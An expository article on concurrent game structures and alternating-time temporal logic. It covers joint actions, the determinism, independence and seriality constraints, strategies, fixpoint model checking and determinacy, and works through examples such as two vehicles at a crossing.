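# Concurrent game structures: how they model agents choosing together, and what their constraints assume

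## Systems whose next state depends on several choosers

A concurrent game structure is a mathematical model of a system whose behavior depends on the choices of several agents. At each step, every agent picks one of the actions open to it, and the combination of picks fixes the next state. Computer scientists developed the model around 2000 to check designs made of interacting parts, such as processors that share a memory. Logicians and AI researchers have since used it to study the broader question of what an agent or group of agents can bring about while others are also acting. Agents are modeled without beliefs or wishes, and anything that settles some of the choices the system leaves open can be one, including a person, a robot, a processor or the whole outside environment.

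### Transition systems

Concurrent game structures build on a simpler model, the transition system, which is a set of states with arrows from each state to the states that can come next. A transition system whose states are labeled with the basic facts that hold there is called a Kripke structure, after the logician Saul Kripke. A path is an infinite route along the arrows, and temporal logics are languages for describing paths. Their operators are X φ (φ holds in the next state), G φ (φ always holds), F φ (φ holds eventually) and φ U ψ (φ holds until ψ does). Branching-time logics such as CTL (computation tree logic) put a quantifier over paths in front of these operators. ∃F φ is true at a state if some path from there reaches a state where φ holds, and ∀F φ is true if every path from there does. A model checker is a program that takes a Kripke structure and a formula and checks whether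 the formula is true.

Kripke structures fit *closed* systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state. A state in such a system can still have several arrows leaving it. Engineers attribute this to internal choice, meaning that the system itself selects which arrow to follow. Since the choice has only one possible source, the model doesn't need to record it.

A Kripke structure does not record who makes each choice, which matters when a choice could belong to either the system or its environment. *Module Checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 1996) compares two drinks machines that repeatedly boil water and then serve tea or coffee. One machine picks the drink itself, while the other lets the customer pick. Both have the same tree of possible executions. The property ∀G∃F tea means that it is always possible that the machine will eventually serve tea. It holds for the first machine but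 not for the second, because every customer may want coffee. An ordinary model checker reports that it holds for both, because it considers only the transitions, and both machines have a transition to tea.

This problem affects only claims of possibility. A requirement on every path has the same result for both machines, because the paths already cover everything that customers might do. To correct claims of possibility, Kupferman and Vardi divided the states into those where the system moves and those where the environment moves, and required a formula to hold however the environment narrows its own options, even down to a single one. Model checking takes linear time for ordinary CTL, but with this requirement it can take time exponential in the length of the formula.

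### What a component can guarantee

An *open* system is one whose behaviour depends on its environment as well as on its own state. The customer machine is open, and so is any component that has to work inside a larger design. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, observed that we can ask of a closed system whether a property holds on all paths and whether it holds on some path. For an open system, we can also ask whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment does.

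Researchers had already asked versions of that question. Those working on program synthesis asked whether some program could meet a specification for every possible input. Control theorists asked whether a controller could keep a machine inside a set of safe states by choosing only the transitions it controlled. Both groups kept the old temporal formulas but changed what made a formula true. Alur and colleagues instead extended the language to express the question, adding an operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a set of agents. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true at a state if the agents in A can act so that φ eventually holds, whatever the other agents do.

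Their example of why this matters comes from computer memory. Several processors share a memory, and the designers want to rule out deadlock, meaning a state from which some processor, call it *a*, can never again get at a memory cell. An earlier verification of a real protocol, for a machine named Gigamax, had put the requirement in CTL:

∀G (∃F read ∧ ∃F write)

At every point on every path, some continuation leads to a read by *a* and some continuation leads to a write. But "some continuation" includes those on which every other processor happens to help, so the formula is true as long as all the processors *could* cooperate to let *a* in. The stronger version reads:

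∀G (⟨⟨a⟩⟩F read ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F write)

The property that is stronger than the CTL one requires that processor *a* be able to gain access no matter what the other processors do. Alur and colleagues call the stronger property "adversarial possibility" and the CTL property "collaborative possibility". They regard the adversarial property as closer to what the designers meant.

Suppose, for example, that processor *b* holds a lock on the cell and can keep or release it at each step. There is always a path on which *b* releases the lock and *a* gets its turn, so the CTL formula is true. But *b* can also keep the lock forever, whatever *a* does, so the stronger formula is false. An engineer who checked only the CTL formula would approve a design in which one faulty processor can shut out another.

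The stronger property also has a practical advantage. If a component satisfies ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F φ, so does any larger system that contains it, because the guarantee holds whatever the component's surroundings do. The CTL property ∃F φ may not carry over, because the path that made it true may depend on moves that the new surroundings never make.

### Agents and coalitions

In a system with several agents, the next state can be made to depend on the *joint action*, which consists of one action for each agent, chosen in the same step. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, and Alur and colleagues both take this approach. Pauly objected to giving each agent its own set of arrows to the states it can bring about, because this treats the agents in isolation. If agent 1 acts to bring about one state and agent 2 another, the arrows don't determine what happens. Demri, Goranko and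 Lange (2016), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logics*, give the example of a carriage that can stand in three positions. One robot can only push it clockwise, another can only push it anticlockwise, and either may wait. Separate arrows for each robot don't specify the next state when both push.

Agents can also pool their choices. A *coalition* is any set of agents, and it can often do what no member can do alone. In Jamroga and Murano (2015), *Module Checking of Strategic Ability*, a cleaning robot works in two cubicles and a separate controller opens and closes the gate between the cubicles. Together they can get the far cubicle cleaned, but neither can do it alone, since the controller may keep the gate shut and the robot may stay where it is.

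The two extreme coalitions correspond to the path quantifiers of CTL. The *grand coalition* contains every agent, so no one is left to interfere, and it can bring about anything that happens on some path. The empty coalition controls nothing, so it guarantees only what holds on all paths. A Kripke structure is the special case with a single agent.

### Three logics of agency

Coalition logic describes what coalitions can force in one step. Pauly presented an early form of it in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999). Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman first published in 1997, describes what coalitions can force over time. STIT logic is a philosophical logic of agency based on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". It grew out of a sentence form that Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff introduced in 1988, according to *Stit and the language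 of agency* (1991).

The philosophical tradition started instead from sentences about what agents do. Belnap and Perloff hold that any such sentence can take the "sees to it that" (STIT) form, so that "I switch on the computer" becomes "I see to it that the computer is on". *Action theories* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, 2018) classifies coalition logic and ATL as dealing only with ability, meaning what an agent could ensure, and STIT as also covering what the agent actually does.

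The models can also be built without joint actions. In *Logic for Social Software*, Pauly (2001) compared coalition logic with ATL and described ATL over *alternating transition systems*, where an agent's choice is a set of possible next states and the system moves to the one state that all the chosen sets share. Pauly showed a limitation of this approach with two generals who must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to attack in the morning or the evening. They win if they attack together and lose otherwise. Whichever time a general picks, victory and defeat both remain possible, so each general's choice is the set {win, lose}. The two sets then share two states, but the model requires exactly one. A modeller can fix this by splitting victory into a morning victory and an evening victory, and defeat likewise. With joint actions, the modeller can avoid splitting the states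 by listing the four combinations of choices and the result of each.

### Game forms and games

The word "game" in "concurrent game structure" is slightly misleading, because in game theory a game includes the players' preferences over the outcomes. Without those preferences, it is a *game form*, which Gibbard's *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) defines as a game without utilities attached to outcomes. Miller's *Power in Game Forms* (2007) credits Gibbard with first making the concept explicit. A game form specifies who can bring about which outcomes. Pauly's thesis makes the same distinction by dealing with "what players can do, not with what they should or will do".

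A concurrent game structure is a game form played repeatedly, with each round's outcome serving as the state for the next. In *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025) give the example of two vehicles at a crossing. Each can move or wait, and they collide if both move at once. The structure includes the crash among the outcomes the vehicles can jointly bring about, but it doesn't include the fact that neither driver wants one. Li and colleagues add this information by ranking, for each agent, the whole futures that might follow. A modeller needs the ranking to call some choices foolish. For example, if one vehicle is still waiting after the other has crossed, continuing to wait is worse for it than moving, whatever the other vehicle does next.

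Li and colleagues also use the phrase "collective choice" for the joint action of all the agents. In a concurrent game structure, nobody votes, adds up preferences or seeks agreement, so two drivers who collide have made a collective choice. Social choice theory, by contrast, studies how a society should decide, given its members' preferences.

A vote fits the model as a special case in which the actions are ballots and the counting rule determines the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the example of the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome, where a proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The other five countries each had an even number of votes, so their votes in favour could never total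 exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide such a proposal. This follows from the game form, without any information about what the six governments wanted.

### The three constraints

The standard definition, in the form that Li and colleagues give it, adds three constraints to the bare idea of agents choosing together.

- **Determinism:** once every agent has picked its action, and the agents can carry out the combination, there is exactly one next state.
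- **Independence of choices:** if each agent can choose its action individually, all of them can choose those actions together.
- **Neverending interaction:** every state has at least one next state.

The names of these three assumptions vary. In *A minimal coalition logic* (2024), Li and Ju call independence of choices "independence of agents" and neverending interaction "seriality". They consider all three assumptions too strong. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026) uses the same terms.

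## States, choice sets and joint actions

The definition that Alur and colleagues published in 2002 implies determinism, independence of choices and neverending interaction without listing them as conditions. Li and colleagues use a later definition that states each constraint separately, which makes it easier to see what would change if one were dropped. The two definitions are equivalent for finite systems. Most work on ATL uses the earlier one, while the later one is more convenient for proofs.

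### Counting moves

Alur and colleagues build a structure from six components:

- a number k ≥ 1 of agents, whom they call players and number from 1 to k;
- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite set Π of propositions, the basic facts that can be true or false at a state;
- a labeling π, where π(q) is the set of propositions true at state q;
- for each agent a and state q, a whole number d_a(q) ≥ 1, which is how many moves a has at q;
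- a transition function δ, which returns the next state.

Moves have no names in this version. Agent a's moves at q are simply the numbers from 1 to d_a(q). A joint action, or "move vector", is a list ⟨j₁, …, j_k⟩ with one number for each agent, and the joint actions at q form the product

D(q) = {1, …, d₁(q)} × … × {1, …, d_k(q)}.

The product contains every combination of one number from each set. If there are two agents, one with two moves and the other with three, D(q) has six members. For each member, δ(q, j₁, …, j_k) is a single state. A state q′ is a *successor* of q if some joint action in D(q) leads from q to q′, and a *computation* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state after the first is a successor of the one before.

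*From ATL to Stit Theory* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) keeps the same design but replaces the numbers with named actions, giving each agent a finite, non-empty set of them at each state. Coalition logic uses nearly the same models. Ramírez Abarca describes a concurrent game structure as one of coalition logic's game models with paths and strategies defined on it.

The number of transitions is the total number of joint actions over all states:

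m = Σ_q d₁(q) × … × d_k(q).

A Kripke structure with n states has at most n² transitions, because it has at most one for each ordered pair of states. A concurrent game structure can have more, because each joint action counts as a separate transition even when several lead to the same state. For example, if twenty agents each have two moves at a state, that state has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions.

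Modellers can avoid writing out such a table by listing rules to try in order. Laroussinie, Markey and Oreiby, in *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of ATL*, call structures with a full transition table explicit and those with a list of rules implicit. A survey by Laroussinie has an example with three agents who each choose 1 or 2. If agent 1 chooses 1, the system goes to state q₀. Otherwise, if agent 2 chooses 2, it goes to q₁, and in all remaining cases it goes to q₂. These three rules replace eight table entries. The last rule must always apply, so that no agent can bring the system to a halt.

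### The crossing in full

The example of the two vehicles at a crossing is small enough to write out completely. Each vehicle can Move or Skip (wait). There are five states: neither vehicle has crossed, only v1 has, only v2 has, both have, or the two have crashed. A vehicle can only Skip after it has crossed or after a crash. The table is adapted from Li and colleagues.

| State | Open to v1 | Open to v2 | Joint action (v1, v2) | Next state |
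|---|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | Move, Skip | Move, Skip | (Skip, Skip) | nobody |
| nobody | Move, Skip | Move, Skip | (Move, Skip) | only v1 |
| nobody | Move, Skip | Move, Skip | (Skip, Move) | only v2 |
| nobody | Move, Skip | Move, Skip | (Move, Move) | crash |
| only v1 | Skip | Move, Skip | (Skip, Skip) | only v1 |
| only v1 | Skip | Move, Skip | (Skip, Move) | both |
| only v2 | Move, Skip | Skip | (Skip, Skip) | only v2 |
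| only v2 | Move, Skip | Skip | (Move, Skip) | both |
| both | Skip | Skip | (Skip, Skip) | both |
| crash | Skip | Skip | (Skip, Skip) | crash |

Each row is one transition. Multiplying the agents' numbers of open actions in each state and adding the products gives the same total, 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10. The states "both" and "crash" are *absorbing*, which means that each has only one transition, back to itself. The model therefore keeps taking steps even after nothing further happens at the crossing.

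### One relation for each joint action

Li and colleagues take their definition from Boudou and Lorini's *Concurrent Game Structures for Temporal STIT Logic* (2018), which used it to connect STIT logic with the models that AI researchers already knew. The definition starts with joint actions and derives from them what each agent can do.

The components are a non-empty set W of states, a set ACT of action names, a labeling of the states, and one relation R_δ for every joint action δ. Here δ stands for a joint action, no longer for the transition function, and δ(i) is agent i's part in it. The relation w R_δ v holds if v can come next when the agents carry out δ at w. The set of all such v is R_δ(w), and if it is empty, the agents cannot carry out δ at w.

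Choice sets are not among the ingredients. They come from the relations:

C_i(w) = {a ∈ ACT : R_δ(w) ≠ ∅ for some joint action δ with δ(i) = a}.

An action is therefore in agent i's choice set if it is i's part of at least one joint action the agents can carry out. In the crossing, Move is in v1's choice set at "only v2", because the table has a row for (Move, Skip) there, but not at "only v1", where no row has v1 moving.

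With these sets in hand, Li and colleagues impose three constraints at every state w:

- **C1 (determinism):** for every joint action δ, R_δ(w) has at most one member.
- **C2 (independence of choices):** if δ(i) ∈ C_i(w) for every agent i, then R_δ(w) ≠ ∅.
- **C3 (neverending interaction):** R_δ(w) ≠ ∅ for at least one joint action δ.

The crossing table satisfies all three. C1 holds because no two rows have the same state and the same joint action. C2 holds because the rows for each state cover every combination of the actions available in it, and C3 holds because every state has at least one row.

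Adding or deleting a single row can break any of these constraints. Suppose a modeller adds a second row for (Move, Move) at "nobody", in which both vehicles brake in time and stay where they are. The joint action then has two possible results, which violates C1. If the modeller instead deletes the existing (Move, Move) row, Move stays in both choice sets because each vehicle can still move while the other waits, but the vehicles can no longer move together, which violates C2. Deleting the only row for "crash" leaves that state with no successor, which violates C3.

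Even without the constraints, the definition of C_i(w) implies that at any state, either all the choice sets are empty or none is. A joint action contains an action for every agent, so one executable joint action puts at least one action in every choice set. No agent can lack an action while others have one, which is why a vehicle that has already driven away still needs Skip.

### From one definition to the other

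Translating Alur and colleagues' definition into relations shows where it contains the three constraints. In the translation, the action names are the numbers from 1 to the largest move count in the structure, and w R_(j₁,…,j_k) v holds exactly when ⟨j₁, …, j_k⟩ is in D(w) and δ(w, j₁, …, j_k) = v.

The choice sets come out as they should, with C_a(w) equal to {1, …, d_a(w)}. No higher number occurs in D(w), and each number in the set does occur, because every other agent has at least one move to combine with it. The constraints then follow:

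- C1 holds because δ is a function, so it returns one state for each joint action.
- C2 holds because D(w) is a product, so it contains every combination of available moves, and δ returns a next state for each.
- C3 holds because every d_a(w) is at least 1, so the product is never empty.

The translation back uses each constraint once. Let d_i(w) be the number of actions in C_i(w), and number those actions from 1. C3 ensures that d_i(w) is at least 1. C2 ensures that every combination of these actions leads to at least one state, and C1 ensures that it leads to at most one. That state becomes the value of the transition function.

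Li and colleagues describe the two versions as interdefinable. Strictly, translating the relational version back into that of Alur and colleagues works only when the set of states and the choice sets are finite, which their definition requires and the relational one does not. The translation also replaces the names of actions with numbers, although no formula of coalition logic or ATL mentions an action by name.

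The relational version makes it easier to drop a single constraint. Boudou and Lorini wanted structures in which a joint action could have several outcomes, because these correspond better to the usual models of STIT logic, so they deleted C1 and kept the other constraints. In the functional version, the same change means redefining δ to return a set of states. Dropping independence would take a larger change, because D(q) could no longer be a product.

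*Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* applies the same approach to coalitions. Its general model gives each joint action of all the agents a set of outcomes, which may be empty. The outcomes of a coalition's action are all those that could result from combining it with some choice by the other agents, and the action is available if it has at least one outcome. For example, at "nobody", v1's Move has the outcomes "only v1" and "crash". Determinism, independence and neverending interaction are separate conditions on this model, and the standard structure is the case in which all three hold.

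Li and Ju prove that, in the standard structure, a coalition's available joint actions are exactly the combinations of its members' available actions. Listing what each agent can do therefore also determines what every coalition can do. They call an agent's available actions *unconditionally* available because the agent can perform any of them regardless of what others do in the same step.

### What a choice set contains

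Availability concerns what can happen, which Li and Ju call its "ontic" sense. They allow that an action can be available to a coalition that does not know about it, does not want to perform it, or would break the law by doing so.

Their example is a closed laboratory after an earthquake, where a damaged container is about to leak toxic gas. Adam and Bob can each put on a gas mask or do nothing, and there are two masks. Whoever does nothing dies. The model still contains all four joint actions, including the one in which both men do nothing, because each is able to do nothing even if he doesn't want to.

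Leaving out forbidden actions limits a model to agents who obey the rules. Suppose a traffic rule requires v2 to give way, and a modeller removes Move from v2's choice set at "nobody". This removes the (Move, Move) row, which is the only way to reach "crash". Model checking will then show that the crossing is safe, but this result holds only for drivers who obey the rule. To find out what happens when v2 breaks it, the modeller has to keep Move in the choice set.

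Choice sets can express preconditions because they can vary from state to state. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with two processes, *a* and *b*, which control the variables x and y respectively. Both variables start out false. While its variable is false, a process can make it true or leave it alone, so it has two moves. Once the variable is true, the process can only leave it alone, so it has one move. The four states therefore have 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 9 transitions in total. If *b* can change y only when x is already true, the modeller reduces *b*'s moves at the starting state from two to one.

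A choice set depends only on the state, so it cannot express a precondition about what another agent is doing in the same step. In a further version of the example, *b* can also change y in the same step that *a* changes x. Alur and colleagues handle this by giving *b* its second move back with a different effect. The move is always available, but it changes y only if *a* is changing x, and otherwise does nothing.

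Moves can also differ in how far they let an agent react within a step. In the last two versions of the example, the environment controls y. In one version it has two moves, which set y to false or to true. In the other it has two more, which set y to the value x is about to take or to the opposite value. Both structures have the same computations, so a list of the possible sequences of states would not distinguish them. But only the environment with four moves can make sure that x and y are always equal, because the other has to choose y without knowing what *a* will do to x.

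In some definitions, choice sets don't depend on the state. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, give every agent the same actions at every state. They call this a simplifying choice and cite earlier work for the result that it loses no generality. In their model of rock-paper-scissors, the players keep choosing among all three actions after one of them has won, but the state no longer changes.

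The crossing shows why this is harmless. At "only v1", where v1 can only Skip, we can add a Move that has the same effect as Skip. We can fill in every other missing action the same way. Each of the five states then has four joint actions, which gives 20 transitions instead of 10. Every new action duplicates one the agent already had, so no coalition gains or loses power. The formula ⟨⟨v1⟩⟩X φ is true if some action of v1 guarantees φ in the next state, and adding a duplicate doesn't change whether such an action exists.

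The method relies on neverending interaction, since an agent with an empty choice set has no action to duplicate. Duplicating actions also means that a human reader can no longer tell from the choice sets that v1 has left the crossing.

### Choices as sets of states

The first version of ATL used alternating transition systems, in which agents choose sets of states instead of actions. In Laroussinie and colleagues' definition, the chosen sets must have exactly one state in common, whatever each agent chooses. This requirement covers both determinism (the intersection never contains two states) and independence (it is never empty).

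The crossing fits this format. At "nobody", the choices are:

- v1 Move: {only v1, crash}
- v1 Skip: {nobody, only v2}
- v2 Move: {only v2, crash}
- v2 Skip: {nobody, only v1}

Any choice by v1 shares exactly one state with any choice by v2. If both move, for example, the shared state is "crash".

This no longer works if the vehicles have good brakes, so that when both try to move they stop in time and the state stays "nobody". Then v1's Move becomes {only v1, nobody}, while v2's Skip is still {nobody, only v1}. These sets share two states, so they do not determine a next state, even though the result of the joint action is clear. Laroussinie remarks that requiring a single shared state makes these systems quite difficult to design in practice.

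The modeller can fix this by splitting states, as with the two generals. If the modeller makes a separate copy of a state for each joint action that leads to it, an agent's choice can be the set of all copies compatible with its action. In the version with brakes, "nobody" splits into one copy where both vehicles wait and another where both try to move.

Such translations always exist. Laroussinie and colleagues show that turning an explicit concurrent game structure into an equivalent alternating transition system takes at most cubic time. The reverse can take exponential time, because the alternating system lists each agent's choices separately, while the explicit table needs an entry for every combination of choices. Translating an alternating system into an implicit structure, which uses rules instead of a table, takes only quadratic time.

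Their standard of equivalence is *alternating bisimulation*, a matching between the states of two models. Matched states must have the same labels, and if a coalition can bring about an outcome from one, it must be able to bring about a matching outcome from the other. Ramírez Abarca cites a 2004 result by Goranko and Jamroga that ATL is the same logic over both kinds of model, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

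### Taking turns

In many systems, two agents never have to choose at once. Alur and colleagues call a structure *turn-based synchronous* if, at every state, at most one agent has more than one move. The others each have a single move, which amounts to waiting, so the next state depends only on the agent whose turn it is.

This permits a simpler description, with a function σ that assigns each state to the agent who moves there and an ordinary transition relation R that gives that agent's options. Every state still needs at least one successor. Since the agent who moves picks the next state directly, there are at most n² transitions, as in a Kripke structure, where a single agent always has the turn.

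Alur and colleagues use a train and a gate controller as their example. The structure has four states:

- **Outside the gate:** the train can stay there or request entry.
- **Entry requested:** the controller can grant the request, refuse it or delay.
- **Entry granted:** the train can enter or give up its permission.
- **In the gate:** the controller can keep the gate closed or reopen it to new requests.

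It is the train's turn at the first and third of these states and the controller's turn at the other two. The four states have 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 9 transitions.

The vehicle crossing is almost turn-based. At "only v1" v2 chooses, at "only v2" v1 chooses, and at "both" and "crash" neither vehicle has a choice. The exception is "nobody", where each vehicle has two actions and must choose without seeing what the other does. A traffic light that let only one vehicle choose at a time would make the whole structure turn-based and the crash impossible, since a crash needs both vehicles to move in the same step.

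The order of turns doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In a *turn-based asynchronous* structure, Alur and colleagues add a scheduler as an extra agent. At every step, all the agents still choose simultaneously, as the definition requires, but the scheduler's choice picks out one other agent, whose move alone determines the next state. The modeller can add a *fairness constraint* to exclude computations in which the scheduler ignores an agent forever. Concurrent game structures can therefore also describe processes that run at different speeds.

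## What an agent or a coalition can force

The crossing table gives the result of every joint action, but a claim such as "v1 can get across" covers many steps. In ATL, the claim is true if v1 has a plan that works whatever v2 does.

### Strategies and outcomes

A *strategy* for an agent is a rule that gives the agent an available action after every finite history of states. One strategy for v1 is to wait until v2 has crossed and then move. This strategy is *memoryless*, because it depends only on the current state. Waiting for exactly two steps and then moving takes memory, because v1 has to count the steps.

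A strategy for a coalition A consists of one strategy for each member. Its *outcomes* from a state q are the computations that can occur from q when the members of A follow their strategies and the other agents take any available action at each step. For example, if v1 always waits, one outcome from "nobody" stays there forever. In every other outcome, v2 moves at some point, and the state is "only v2" from then on.

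The operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ combines "there is a strategy" with "for every outcome". At a state q:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true if A has a strategy such that φ holds at the next state of every outcome from q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true if A has a strategy such that φ holds at every state of every outcome.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true if A has a strategy such that every outcome reaches a state where ψ holds, and φ holds at every state before it.

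The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). Alur and colleagues use these definitions and count the current state as part of the outcome. Li and colleagues start "always" (G) and "until" (U) at the next state, so in their version ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ can be true at a state where φ is false.

### The coalition chooses first

Alur and colleagues explain the operator through a game between a protagonist, who controls the members of A, and an antagonist, who controls everyone else. In each round, the protagonist chooses an action for every member of A, and then the antagonist chooses actions for the other agents. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true if the protagonist has a way to win whatever the antagonist does.

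For a single step, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ means that *there are* actions for A such that, *for all* actions of the others, φ holds next. Reversing the order of "there are" and "for all" gives a weaker claim, in which A may choose a different action for each combination of actions the others might take. The order affects only the meaning of "can force", and the agents in the model still act at the same time.

The state "nobody" shows the difference. These are its four joint actions:

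| | v2 moves | v2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **v1 moves** | crash | only v1 |
| **v1 waits** | only v2 | nobody |

The formula ⟨⟨v1⟩⟩X (exactly one across) is false, because v1 cannot force exactly one vehicle to be across after the next step. To do so, v1 would need a row in which both entries meet this goal, and neither row qualifies. Each column does contain an entry that meets it, so for every choice by v2, v1 has a choice that succeeds, which is to do the opposite. But v1 would have to see v2's choice first to be sure of succeeding.

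A strategy can respond to other agents' actions only in later steps, and only to the extent that those actions changed the state.

### All paths and some path

Under these definitions, the empty coalition corresponds to CTL's ∀ and the grand coalition to CTL's ∃. The empty coalition has exactly one strategy, which assigns no actions, so its outcomes are all the computations from the current state.

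A strategy for the grand coalition fixes one joint action at each step. Transitions are deterministic, so each joint action leads to one next state, and the strategy has a single outcome. That outcome can be any path, because each agent can choose its own action in every joint action along the path.

Formulas can put one coalition's ability inside another's. For the train and gate controller, Alur and colleagues write:

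⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ((outside ∧ ¬granted) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G outside)

On every path, whenever the train is outside the gate without permission, the controller can keep it outside forever.

In ATL, the strategies chosen for an outer operator no longer apply inside an inner one. Laroussinie illustrates what this prevents ATL from expressing with the requirement that a server have one strategy under which each client can get its requests granted. If the inner operator names only the client, the client must succeed even if the server drops its strategy. If the inner operator also names the server, the server may use a different strategy for each client. Laroussinie describes an extension of ATL that expresses the requirement by keeping the server's strategy in force inside the inner operator.

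### Working backwards from the goal

A model checker can find all the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true without trying strategies one by one. It uses an operation Pre(A, S), which returns the states from which A can force the next state into the set S.

1. Let S be the set of states where φ holds.
2. Add every state in Pre(A, S) to S.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new. The formula is true at exactly the states now in S.

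The procedure stops because there are finitely many states. If a state enters S in round k, A has actions there that lead to a state already in S, and by repeating this A reaches φ within k steps. If a state never enters S, the others can answer every choice A makes there in a way that keeps the next state outside S. They can do this forever, so no strategy of A works, even one with unlimited memory. This is why memoryless strategies are enough for ATL, as Alur and colleagues point out.

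At the crossing, consider first whether the two vehicles together can get both across:

- **Start:** S contains only "both".
- **Round 1:** "only v1" enters, because v2 can move while v1 waits. "Only v2" enters in the same way.
- **Round 2:** "nobody" enters, because one vehicle can move while the other waits.
- **Round 3:** nothing enters, because "crash" leads only to itself.

The start state is in S, so ⟨⟨v1, v2⟩⟩F both is true there. For v1 acting alone, with the goal that v1 is across, the run is shorter:

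- **Start:** S contains "only v1" and "both".
- **Round 1:** "only v2" enters, because v1 can move and v2 can only wait.
- **Round 2:** nothing enters. At "nobody", moving leads to "crash" if v2 also moves, and waiting leads back to "nobody" if v2 also waits.

The iteration stops before it reaches the start state, so v1 cannot force its own crossing.

For ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ, the procedure instead starts with all the states where φ holds and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot force the next state to stay in the set. If φ is "no crash", the starting set contains every state except "crash". No state is removed, because v1 can stay in the set from each of the four states by waiting, so v1 can always avoid a crash.

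v1 could force its own crossing if v2 were sure to move eventually. It would wait for v2 to cross and then follow. A modeller can add this assumption as a fairness constraint, but constraints vary in strength. A *weak* constraint requires an agent to take an option again and again if the option is continuously available from some point on. A *strong* constraint also applies when the option keeps coming and going. Alur and colleagues show that the train needs the strong version to be sure of entering the gate. The controller can refuse each request and send the train back outside, where there is no request to grant. Granting is then never continuously available, and the weak constraint allows the controller to refuse forever.

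### Determinism and determinacy

Determinism is easy to confuse with *determinacy*, a property of games. A game is determined if either one side can force its goal or the other side can prevent that goal from being reached.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same time. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. As a concurrent game structure, the game has a start state, where four joint actions are possible, and two absorbing states, one for each winner. It satisfies all three constraints, because each joint action has one result, the players can carry out every combination of actions, and every state has a successor.

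The game is deterministic but not determined. Player 1 cannot force a match, because player 2 might show the opposite, and player 2 cannot force a mismatch, because player 1 might show the same. So ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X match and ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬match are both false. The crossing contains the same game. At "nobody", v1 cannot force exactly one vehicle to be across after the next step, and v2 cannot prevent it.

If a model checker reports that ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G safe is false, the controller has no strategy that guarantees safety, but the other agents may not have a strategy that guarantees an accident. In turn-based structures they do have one, because games of this kind are determined there.

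Simultaneous choice doesn't always destroy determinacy. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, treat the choice at each state as a table with one player's actions as rows and the other's as columns. They call a table determined if, however one divides its outcomes into wins for the row player and wins for the column player, either some row contains only wins for the row player or some column contains only wins for the column player. One of their examples has three rows, three columns and three outcomes, x, y and z:

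| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **row 1** | x | x | z |
| **row 2** | x | y | y |
| **row 3** | z | y | z |

Each row and each column leaves out exactly one outcome, so each player in effect vetoes one. A player who accepts either of two outcomes can force one of them by vetoing the third. The table is therefore determined, even though neither player sees the other's choice.

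Bordais and colleagues prove that if the table at every state is determined, the whole game is determined for a very broad class of goals, including everything ATL can express. A single table that is not determined is enough to build a game in which neither player can force a win.

### The cost of checking

Alur and colleagues show that ATL model checking takes time proportional to m × ℓ, where m is the number of transitions and ℓ is the length of the formula. To get this bound, they split each step in two. The coalition's choice leads to a new intermediate state, and the other agents' choice leads from there to the next original state. For v1 at the crossing, this adds one intermediate state for each action open to v1 at each of the five original states, seven in all. The resulting turn-based game has 17 transitions, and a known method solves such games in linear time.

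"Linear" here means linear in the size of the full transition table, which can be far larger than the description an engineer writes. A system described by 30 true-or-false variables can have more than a billion states. In *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier result that, for a compact modelling language, model checking is complete for exponential time with ATL and for polynomial space with coalition logic.

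Cost also rises with the expressive power of the logic. In ATL, every temporal operator must come directly after a coalition operator. ATL* drops this rule, so one strategy can have a combined goal:

⟨⟨v1⟩⟩(G ¬crash ∧ (F v2 across → F v1 across))

This means that v1 has a single strategy that both avoids crashes and gets v1 across if v2 ever crosses. It is true at "nobody", because v1 can wait for v2 and then follow.

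A coalition can need memory to achieve a combination of goals. Najib (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, describes two warehouse robots that can carry a pallet only if both choose the same loading bay. Other traffic may block the aisle, but after a failed attempt the aisle is always clear for the next one. The robots have to serve both bays again and again. No memoryless strategy guarantees this, because the robots would make the same choice every time they returned to the same state. A strategy that remembers only which bay they served last does guarantee it.

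Model checking for ATL* is complete for doubly exponential time, meaning the time can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. For a formula of fixed length, the time is polynomial in the size of the structure. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli (2025), in *ATL\*AS*, built the first tool for full ATL* over infinite computations. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) identifies parts of ATL* where memoryless strategies suffice. Model checking these parts takes only polynomial space, because a model checker can try each memoryless strategy in turn and check the paths it allows.

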